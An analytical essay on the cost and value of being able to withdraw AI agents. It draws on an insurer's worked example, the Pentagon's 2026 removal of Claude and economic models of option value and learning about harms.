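OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas, and preferred its warmth. When it announced the removal, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and the share was low partly because GPT-4o was no longer the default. But running the old and new models side by side had given most users time to move.

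The episode involved a chatbot that people talked to every day, and OpenAI was replacing it with another. A labelling agent is unlikely to inspire such affection, but its users may still depend on it. A fraud investigator, for example, may have built a spreadsheet around its labels. The insurer can reduce the disruption by announcing a date and keeping the agent available during the changeover, unless the agent is doing harm that must be stopped immediately.

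### Lost service and old mistakes

The length of the disruption depends on the longest chain of tasks that have to happen one after another. The insurer needs three months to recruit clerks and then two to train them. Meanwhile, engineers can rebuild the integrations in three months and the compliance team can renew the approvals in two. Normal service therefore returns after five months, and hiring more engineers wouldn't bring it back sooner.

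If overtime, temporary contractors, late-payment penalties and lost customers cost the insurer £200,000 a month, five months cost £1 million. With a trained team and a working screen for entering labels, it might need only two weeks, which would cost £100,000.

A backlog can make the disruption last longer. If the contractors can label only 40,000 of the 50,000 claims that arrive each month, 50,000 will be waiting after five months. A new team that can handle 55,000 a month would need another ten months to clear them. The £1 million estimate assumes that the insurer pays for enough contractors to keep up.

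The insurer may also have to recheck the agent's past work. At four minutes a claim and £30 an hour, each check costs £2. If a fault began two months before the withdrawal, checking all 100,000 claims since then would cost £200,000. If nobody knows when it began, checking two years of claims would cost £2.4 million, more than all the other components together.

Some firms withdraw AI agents without knowing what went wrong. The communications company Sinch commissioned a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers about customer-facing AI agents. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that the most common trigger for withdrawing an agent was exposure of customer data, but in 16% of cases the trigger was an inability to diagnose the problem.

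The insurer could narrow the search cheaply by checking 300 randomly chosen claims from each of the 24 months, which would cost £14,400. If the agent normally gets 2% of labels wrong and the fault raised this to 6%, a month's sample would contain about six errors before the fault and 18 after it. The insurer could usually tell from this roughly when the fault began.

Reversible design does little to reduce this component, because the mistakes happened before anyone decided to withdraw the agent. Better records do help, especially if they link each label to the version of the agent that produced it.

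### Rehearsing a day without the agent

The insurer can estimate most of these costs while the agent is still working well. It starts by mapping everything that depends on the agent. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix told IT Brew that the software IT departments already use to track their equipment can also help find an agent's connections. That software won't find people who read the labels and act on them, so somebody also has to ask around.

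The next step is to estimate the cost of each component, preferably with a low figure, a best guess and a high figure. The people who would do the work should supply these figures. Delays are recorded in weeks, and only those on the longest chain of dependent tasks count towards lost service.

Then the insurer should test its estimates by switching the agent off for a day. The Polish colonoscopy centres are a good model, although they were doing research. They recorded how well doctors did on days when the tool was off. The insurer could pick a working day at random each quarter, send that day's claims to people, and measure their speed and accuracy.

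Suppose the insurer receives about 2,400 claims each working day and assumes that a clerk can label 120 a day, so it would need 20 clerks. In the rehearsal, five former clerks return from other departments to label one region's claims and manage only 100 each. At that rate the insurer would need 24 clerks, which raises the staff component from £700,000 to £840,000. It may also find that one of the five can no longer log in.

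An insurer whose agent is deeply integrated into its operations should begin by rehearsing in a small region, because a full day without the agent could do real damage. Even a successful day may be misleading, since people can work unusually hard for eight hours and a day in the middle of the month won't test the month-end accounts. An occasional week-long rehearsal would catch more, though not the dependencies that take longest to show.

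The insurer has to repeat this estimate because the walk-back cost grows with use. In the agent's first week, two systems used its labels and all 20 clerks were still employed, so going back would have cost perhaps £80,000. Two years later, it would cost £2.5 million. Nobody decided on that increase. The cost rose a little each time an engineer connected another system or a clerk left without being replaced. A sensible rule would be to update the estimate every six months, and whenever a major system is about to start using the agent's output.

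Few organisations could do this for every agent. The research firm Gartner predicts that the average large global company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, according to ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026). Most will probably resemble the newsletter agent, which the shop can drop in an afternoon. The effort should go to agents that many systems use or that have replaced a team.

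### The break-even probability

Before building the labelling agent, the insurer could have compared two designs. In the deeply wired design, the agent connects directly to the other systems and the insurer lets the clerks go. In the reversible design, the insurer adds the clerks' screen and keeps a small team practised at labelling, which costs an extra £0.4 million over the agent's life.

| Cost of withdrawal (£ million) | Deeply wired | Reversible |
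|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding integrations | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Staff and skills | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lost service | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rechecking past work | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Lost service includes the time needed for approvals and the customers who leave. Recovering the agent's notes costs too little to change the totals.

The reversible design costs an extra £0.4 million whether or not the insurer ever withdraws the agent, but it makes withdrawal £2 million cheaper. If *p* is the probability of withdrawal during the agent's life, the expected cost in £ million is 2.5*p* for the deeply wired design and 0.4 + 0.5*p* for the reversible one. These are equal when *p* is 0.4 ÷ 2.0, or 20%, so the reversible design is cheaper on average if the chance of withdrawal exceeds 20%.

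Nobody can reliably estimate *p*, but the insurer needs to know only whether it is above or below 20%. If its finance director thinks the chance is 30% and its head of IT thinks 70%, they can still agree on the design because both estimates are above the threshold. If a third manager thinks it is 5%, the disagreement is worth discussing because it could change the design. It may help to restate the threshold as a yearly rate, which is about 4.4% for a deployment with a life of five years.

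Surveys can't show which side of the threshold an agent is on. In Sinch's survey, 74% of companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. Yet Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of the organisations it surveyed reported project failure or a negative return. When costs began to outweigh the value of their agents, 24% of KPMG's respondents scaled back a deployment and 25% delayed or paused one, according to PPC Land.

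These surveys measured different things, and none measured the chance that a company will withdraw a particular agent. A company with many agents is likely to withdraw at least one even if the chance for each is low. Jitterbit's average respondent had 28 agents. If each agent independently has a 4.7% chance of a rollback, 74% of companies with 28 agents will roll back at least one. For companies with five agents to reach 74%, the chance per agent would have to be about 24%. Sinch's result is therefore compatible with per-agent probabilities on both sides of the insurer's threshold.

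Sinch's figure was even higher, at 81%, among companies with the most mature systems for overseeing AI. Those companies may be better at noticing problems or more willing to act on them, so a high withdrawal rate isn't necessarily a sign of bad management.

If the insurer's managers still can't agree, they could compare regrets, as in the earlier choice between claims plans. Withdrawing the agent would cost £1.6 million more with the deeply wired design than with the reversible one, while the reversible design would waste £0.4 million if the agent were never withdrawn. The reversible design therefore has the smaller maximum regret, though a manager with strong evidence that *p* is below 5% would have good reason to reject it.

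The costs are also uncertain, and the threshold depends on them. If the reversible design saved only £1 million on withdrawal, it would need a 40% chance of withdrawal to pay for itself. If it saved £4 million, the threshold would be 10%. If the insurer discounts future costs at 8% a year, saving £2 million on a withdrawal three years from now is worth about £1.6 million today, which raises the threshold to 25%. The insurer will probably learn more by improving its estimate of the largest costs, for example through a rehearsal, than by arguing over the exact value of *p*.

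### Costs missing from the sum

The calculation includes only costs that the insurer pays. A family waiting for a flood payment may have to borrow money while the new clerks learn their jobs, and a claimant whom the agent wrongly marked as suspicious may have trouble getting insurance elsewhere. If delays cost claimants £90,000 a month in total, five months would cost them £450,000 and two weeks £45,000. Including these losses would lower the threshold from 20% to about 17%. Some harms, such as the disclosure of a diagnosis, are hard to price, and the insurer should list them next to the sum.

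The sum also leaves out benefits that the insurer might lose by keeping the agent loosely integrated, which would raise the threshold.

The estimate also does not allow for many companies withdrawing agents at once. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost the model at the same time. If insurers across the country had to replace their claims agents in the same month, they would compete for the same experienced clerks, and £15,000 might no longer be enough to recruit and train each one.

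A high walk-back cost can keep a bad agent in use. Suppose the insurer discovers that its agent will do £1 million more harm than good over its remaining life. With the reversible design, withdrawing the agent costs £0.5 million, so it is worthwhile. With the deeply wired design, withdrawal costs £2.5 million, so an insurer minimising its own costs would keep the agent and accept the £1 million loss. The break-even calculation omits this loss because it uses the same withdrawal rate for both designs.

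## How the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude models from its systems. Officials and contractors had predicted how difficult the removal would be, so the case is a rare chance to check estimates of how hard it is to reverse an AI deployment.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a California judge struck down one designation on August 27, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25, which lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

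### Three deadlines

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on February 27 and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The formal letters to Anthropic were dated March 3, according to law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a senior official confirmed the notice on March 5. News stories date the designation to any of these three days, depending on which step they count.

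The deadline then moved twice. In a March 6 memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On April 2, Davies signed a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed the second memo and noted that Davies had dropped the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The California judge had temporarily blocked one of the designations a week before the second memo, which may explain the change.

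| Order | Deadline | Days between the deadline and October 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | August 27 | 39 |
| Davies's first memo, March 6 | September 2 | 33 |
| Davies's second memo, April 2 | September 29 | 6 |

On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's story in full as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* includes the same statement from a spokesperson.

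The BBC measured the delay from the August target and reported that the reason for it was unclear. Under the April memo, the Pentagon was at most six days late, and it may have been on time, because the statement gave no date for the last use. Several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, but that week began on September 28, a day before the final deadline.

Accounts of the last month are hard to reconcile. On September 10 Emil Michael, the undersecretary who acts as the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael also said all the work involving the software company Palantir had moved "months ago". Yet the BBC's sources said Claude was still widely used in late September, including for intelligence gathering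 and for military operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the last 10% included some of the most important work. It is unclear whether Michael was counting systems, users or requests.

Passing the order down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. On July 9, after 98 of the 180 days had passed, its research laboratory wrote to contractors, telling them to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who first learned of the requirement from the letter had under eight weeks to comply.

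### What relied on Claude

Just before the ban, Claude was one of only two large generative AI models available on the Pentagon's classified networks and the only one near the leading edge, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026). A defence official said this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud service. The Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

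The most important dependency was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence and identifying possible targets. Analysts use it to search satellite images and drone footage, and Claude helped them sort and summarise what they found. Maven also contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

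Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon used Claude Code to write programs, and some had created agents to sift through large amounts of data. Other staff used Claude to query large datasets. After the order to stop using Claude, some of them went back to doing this by hand in Microsoft Excel, an official told Reuters in a story carried by Military Times.

Contractors could be relying on Claude without knowing it, because software companies often build on one another's products. Breaking Defense pointed out that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex.

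Most of this was easier than removing a fully autonomous agent. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. If people read a model's summaries and decide what to do next, engineers can replace the model without rebuilding everything downstream. The insurer's labelling agent would be harder to remove because 15 systems act on its output.

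### Forecasts and outcomes

The forecasts below come from Defense One, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic*, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and Military Times.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute, in February | Three months or longer before classified networks had another model as powerful, and perhaps a year or more to replace what Claude did | Michael put the move at about 90% complete after six and a half months |
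| Emil Michael, on March 17 | Replacement within six months, with "minimal" disruption | The Pentagon announced the end of use after just over seven months, and some staff reported disruption |
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on March 17 | More than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Claude | The BBC's sources said those operations still used Claude in late September |
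| Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one | Use of Claude ended sooner, but that doesn't reveal how long certification took |

Michael came closest on timing, missing the original deadline by at most 39 days, but had not expected the removal to be trivial. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts* quotes a television interview in which Michael conceded that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop".

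Saunders may have been right about what happens when one system replaces another. The Pentagon may have avoided much of that process by putting a new model into Maven and keeping the rest of Maven's approvals. Some smaller systems could also have lost Claude in September and still be waiting for a certified replacement. It isn't clear from public accounts of the withdrawal whether either of these happened.

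The forecast of minimal disruption is harder to judge. In September Michael said the transition had "been great", and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. On October 11 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had caused no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

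Both had reasons to say so. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and defended the ban, while Palantir sells software that lets customers switch models, which Sankar credited with driving its commercial growth. The people who complained weren't neutral either. Many preferred Claude, some hoped to get it back, and most spoke anonymously. Neither side offered a comparison of how quickly and accurately analysts worked before and after the change, which would be much better evidence than their impressions.

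### Where the costs fell

The reported costs fall under four of the headings used to estimate walk-back cost: software, approvals, skills and lost service.

Installing another model was apparently easier than adapting the systems and procedures built around Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". But people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would need to change how they fed data into the models, revisit how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements worked as expected. Palantir's own products may not have been ready for a quick change. Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on March 12 that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and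 would "probably" work with other models in future.

Approvals added time because each replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. One contractor expected recertification to take months, less time than Saunders had forecast.

The skills at risk were mostly knowledge of Claude. After months of use, people had learned which prompts worked badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the new model's. Staff with the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. The harm could be serious in intelligence work and still never appear in a budget, because an analyst who misses an unfamiliar kind of error may not find out.

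The disruption included a return to Excel and the loss of Claude Code and of agents that developers had made for themselves. One official who found the change wasteful said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Another senior official said developers were frustrated but shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. Putting Claude on that platform with the same limits might not have helped much, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm done by the withdrawal.

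The total cost isn't public. In October the Congressional Research Service was still listing the difficulty and cost of switching models among the questions Congress might ask. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, is no guide to the cost of switching, because that figure is what the Pentagon had agreed to pay for AI. Much of the expense probably fell on contractors or went into staff time that nobody recorded separately.

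### Why it took months and not years

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. It had signed contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, at the same time as Anthropic's. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and Michael said in mid-March that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models. By May 1, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had also agreed to provide AI for classified systems. Without those companies, the Pentagon would have had to choose between keeping Claude and doing the work without a leading model.

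The Pentagon also kept the Maven platform. In March it reportedly decided to make Maven a "program of record", which makes adoption across the military easier, even though Maven still used Claude, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Analysts could therefore keep their data and much of their familiar software while engineers replaced the model. Some users moved away from Claude early. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said the corps would not be using Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

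The phase-out did a lot to limit the disruption. The US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the ban, and the military kept using Claude during the war. Davies also let units apply to keep it past the deadline for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Staff could try a replacement while the old model was still available, as most ChatGPT users could before OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time.

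An organisation can't count on having seven months to remove a model. Claude was still doing its job when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and to the risk that they might one day limit an operation. If investigators had found Claude sending secrets to a foreign government, the Pentagon would have had to stop using it that day, before OpenAI's models were in place and while Maven's workflows were still built around Claude. The walk-back cost could then have been far higher.

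Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. They had reason to plan for restoring it, since Breaking Defense noted that a court might order agencies and contractors to undo the removal. A contractor who had deleted every Claude workflow in April would then have paid both to remove the workflows and to rebuild them.

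Michael later said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. According to Sankar, people who build applications at the Pentagon now choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. That should make the next supplier easier to remove, but only if teams test their workflows on more than one model.

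### One model for another

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' AI, so the withdrawal didn't show whether the military could work without AI at all. The closest evidence comes from the staff who went back to Excel, but the reports don't include how many there were, how much slower they worked or how long it lasted.

Sankar's figures suggest how much harder that would be. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can do it in four hours. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of labour, 1,000 times as much as the new one. Sankar has an interest in making the difference look large, and the two methods may not produce plans of the same quality. But even if the ratio were 100, a command that now has one planner for this work would need 100 to keep the same pace without AI, and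 having Grok and ChatGPT available wouldn't help it find them.

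## Why the ability to go back has value

A military command that keeps enough planners to work without AI is paying for something it may never use, and so is an insurer that keeps some clerks in practice. The usual justification is that reversibility buys time, because an organisation can use agents now and decide how far to rely on them when it knows more. The argument has four premises:

1. The harms of the deployment are uncertain.
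2. Information about them will arrive, and some of it could change the decision.
3. A reversible deployment lets the organisation act on that information.
4. Keeping the choice open costs less than it is worth.

If all four are true, a reversible deployment is better than a permanent one of the same size, but any of them can fail. An insurer that would keep its agent whatever it found out gains nothing from being able to remove it. Someone also has to notice the harm in time and be willing to stop, and keeping an agent easy to remove may mean giving up the benefits of closer integration.

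The premises don't determine how quickly an organisation should adopt AI agents. An organisation that wants to keep its choices open could wait until it knows more, or it could start now and make sure it can go back. The better choice depends largely on where the information comes from.

### A forest worth waiting for

Economists first developed the argument to analyze decisions about nature. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, the French economist Claude Henry studied irreversible choices, such as developing wild land. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* explains their idea using a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming.

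Suppose farmland would yield 70 in each of two periods (the figures are invented). The forest yields 20 in the first period. In the second, there is an equal chance that its plants turn out to be valuable and it yields 200, or that they don't and it yields 20. By then the owner will know whether the plants are valuable.

| Plan | Plants prove valuable | Plants prove ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
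| Clear the forest now | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Keep it for good | 220 | 40 | 130 |
| Keep it now, decide later | 220 | 90 | 155 |

An owner who compared only the first two plans would clear the forest, but keeping it and deciding later is worth 15 more than clearing it now. Quasi-option value is the OECD's term for this gain over the better of the two immediate commitments.

The whole gain comes from learning. If the owner knew no more in the second period than today, keeping the forest would be worth at most 130, and clearing it would be the right choice. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this kind of option value cannot exceed the value of information. Here, an owner who found out about the plants at the start would earn 220 or 140, an average of 180. Knowing at once is therefore worth 40, and being able to wait is worth less than that.

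*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) shows that the original result holds if benefits are linear or the choice is all-or-nothing. In those cases, a decision-maker who expects to learn should put off an irreversible investment, even at some cost. Economists have disagreed about how far this extends to more complicated benefits and to choices of degree, such as how much of the forest to clear. Narain and colleagues argue that it extends widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

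Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait for better information, so the value of that chance is part of the factory's cost. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes Dixit and Pindyck's option value from the environmental economists', although both concern uncertain and irreversible choices.

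A firm may also be able to sell the factory later. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that the option to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the option to disinvest raises it. An insurer considering a labelling agent has a reason to wait because it can adopt the agent next year. It also has a reason to adopt the agent now if it can remove it later.

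Neither option is necessarily worth much. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Both options are also matters of degree, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, and waiting can gradually reduce the benefits or miss the opportunity altogether.

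In the forest example, the information arrives by itself, and clearing the forest teaches nobody more about its plants. Agents are different because some of their harms appear only when people use them.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, asks whether society should delay AI until it understands the harms, and finds that the answer depends on how people learn about them. A 2024 draft of the article sets out a model with two periods. A "social planner", a hypothetical decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses how much AI to adopt in each period.

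- *x* is the share of possible uses that adopt AI in the first period, from 0 to 1.
- *b* is the benefit of full adoption for one period.
- *d* is the damage that full adoption does in one period if AI turns out to be harmful. It is larger than *b*, so a planner who knew about the harm would want no AI.
- *μ* is the probability, at the start, that AI is harmful.
- *δ* is the weight on the second period, slightly below 1 because later gains count for less.

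Learning by doing means finding out about harms through use. In the model, if AI is harmful, the planner discovers this before the second period with probability *x*, which is 0 with no adoption and 1 with full adoption.

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt AI whenever *b* − *μd* is positive, or equivalently when *μ* is below *b*/*d* = 25%.

Now take a planner who will adopt AI fully in the second period unless harm has appeared. Using AI for a share *x* now and for everything later, without reacting to any news, is worth (*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) on average. Reacting adds something to this. With probability *μx*, AI is harmful and the planner finds out. If adoption is reversible, the planner then stops completely and avoids a net loss of *d* − *b* in the second period. The total value is:

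(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*

If adoption is permanent, the planner can avoid harm only in the share 1 − *x* that has not yet adopted AI, so the total is:

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The only difference is the factor 1 − *x* at the end, but it has a large effect on the best plan.

If adoption is reversible, the best choice is either full adoption or none. Full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*, which is positive if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), or about 39%. A planner who thinks the chance of harm is 30% should adopt AI everywhere, despite expecting to lose 0.2 in the first period, because the 70% chance of having a safe technology in the second period is worth 0.63.

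With permanent adoption, the planner should adopt fully only if *μ* is at most *b*/((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*), or about 15%. Above that, the best share is:

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *μd*)/(2*δμ*(*d* − *b*))

At *μ* = 20% this comes to about 69%. Adopting more would make the planner more likely to discover any harm but would leave less to protect from it. Partial adoption is better than not adopting at all until *μ* reaches about 29%.

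The 2024 draft gives higher limits because of two errors. A wrong sign in the formula for reversible adoption would give a limit of 61%, and a missing comparison with staying out gives 33%. At both values, the draft's own payoffs imply an average loss.

Reversibility can be a reason to adopt faster. A planner who thinks the chance of harm is 30% would not adopt AI if adoption were permanent or if there were nothing to learn. The same planner should adopt AI everywhere if it is possible to learn more and to stop.

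### How much a way back is worth

We can also use the payoffs to quantify the fourth premise, that keeping the choice open is worth more than what the planner gives up for it. The planner should be willing to give up as much as the difference in payoff between the best reversible plan and the best permanent one. In the table, a value of 1 equals the benefit of using safe AI everywhere for one period.

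| Chance that AI is harmful | Best reversible plan | Best permanent plan | Value of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Adopt fully, 1.66 | Adopt fully, 1.52 | 0.14 |
| 10% | Adopt fully, 1.41 | Adopt fully, 1.14 | 0.27 |
| 20% | Adopt fully, 0.92 | Adopt 69%, 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 30% | Adopt fully, 0.43 | Stay out, 0 | 0.43 |
| 40% | Stay out, 0 | Stay out, 0 | 0 |

If it cost 0.3 to make AI reversible, the planner should pay at 20% or 30% but not at 5% or 10%. Reversibility is worth little to a planner who is nearly sure that AI is safe and nothing to one who wouldn't adopt it anyway. It is worth most to a planner who might reasonably either adopt AI or reject it.

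Anything that limits the damage makes reversibility less valuable. If better safeguards cut *d* from 4 to 3, the value of reversibility at *μ* = 20% falls from 0.49 to 0.36. An insurer that caps each automatic payment at £100 has less need for a quick way to remove its agent.

The weakest assumption in the model is that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to the scale of use. This assumption makes small trials almost useless to a pessimist. At *μ* = 30%, a planner who adopted AI for 10% of uses and saw no harm would still be too worried to expand, so the trial would only lose money. Seeing no harm could change the planner's mind only if the trial covered at least 22% of uses.

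Real trials can be much more informative than that. An insurer that handles 50,000 claims a month can learn a good deal about its error rate by carefully checking 400 of them. Suppose a closely watched trial covering 5% of uses would reveal harm 90% of the time. At *μ* = 30%, starting with the trial is worth about 0.54, compared with 0.43 for adopting AI everywhere at once. The trial would still be worth about 0.50 if nobody could withdraw AI from that 5%, so reversibility adds only about 0.04.

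This is a serious objection to paying for reversibility, because it suggests that an organisation could instead test on a small scale and then commit. Economists have proposed similar policies. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, then use the test results to decide whether to release it to the public or withdraw it. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also favours small-scale experiments because they can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

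The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. A short trial on 5% of claims can reveal that an agent misreads flood reports, but not what happens once the experienced clerks have left and 15 systems use the labels, because those conditions exist only after a large deployment has run for some time. The ability to reverse a full-scale deployment is still valuable for harms that appear only under those conditions.

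The model also assumes that full adoption always reveals harm within one period. If the planner notices harm only half the time, full reversible adoption is worthwhile up to about 30% rather than 39%. The limit is the same for a planner who always notices harm but can reverse adoption only half the time, because a harm that goes unnoticed does as much damage as one that can't be stopped.

### Learning by waiting

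Learning by waiting is learning that comes with time, regardless of how much an organization uses AI agents. An insurer that uses none can still test new models on old claims, read about other insurers' lawsuits and see what regulators decide. Gans calls this "lab learning", though much of it happens outside laboratories.

The table below compares the two kinds of learning using the same figures as before, on the assumption that one period of waiting would certainly reveal any harm.

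| Source of information | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adopt fully up to 25% | Adopt fully up to 25% |
| Use | Adopt fully up to 39% | Adopt fully up to 15%, partly up to 29% |
| Time | Adopt fully up to 25%, otherwise wait | Adopt fully up to 15%, otherwise wait |

If the planner learns as time passes and can reverse adoption, today's choice affects neither what the planner will know tomorrow nor what the planner can do then. The planner should therefore use AI today if its expected benefit today exceeds its expected harm. If adoption is permanent and *μ* is 20%, a planner who learns from using AI should adopt it for 69% of uses, while a planner who faces the same odds and stakes but learns as time passes should not adopt it for any use yet.

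Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that information comes only with time. In their model, many sectors of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, some sectors using the new technology can't switch back. A sector should switch to it when:

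extra output today > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss from being stuck)

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The loss from being stuck includes the output that the old technology would have produced, as well as the damage.

The best policy is gradual adoption. When sectors differ only in how much damage they could suffer, those that could suffer the least adopt first, and others follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In one illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new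 one improves by 3.8%.

Faster progress slows adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In Tewari's model of a single firm, faster progress also favours delay, but there the reason is that a firm that waits can buy a better system. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, however, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress speeds up adoption.

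The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, not forecasts. The illustration assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching gains nothing at first. By the paper's formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case. This assumption doesn't fit an insurer whose agent already saves money.

In the formula, the speed of adoption also depends heavily on whether sectors can switch back. If every sector could, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old. Suppose good design cut *η* from 50% to 5% and nothing else changed. In the case with 2.6% growth, full adoption would take about 15 years instead of about 43, even though nobody in the model learns from using the technology.

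The two papers disagree mainly about how people discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that learning does not depend on use, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might add to the risks. Gans argues that laboratory tests can find direct effects but miss those that arise as people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broader effects after release.

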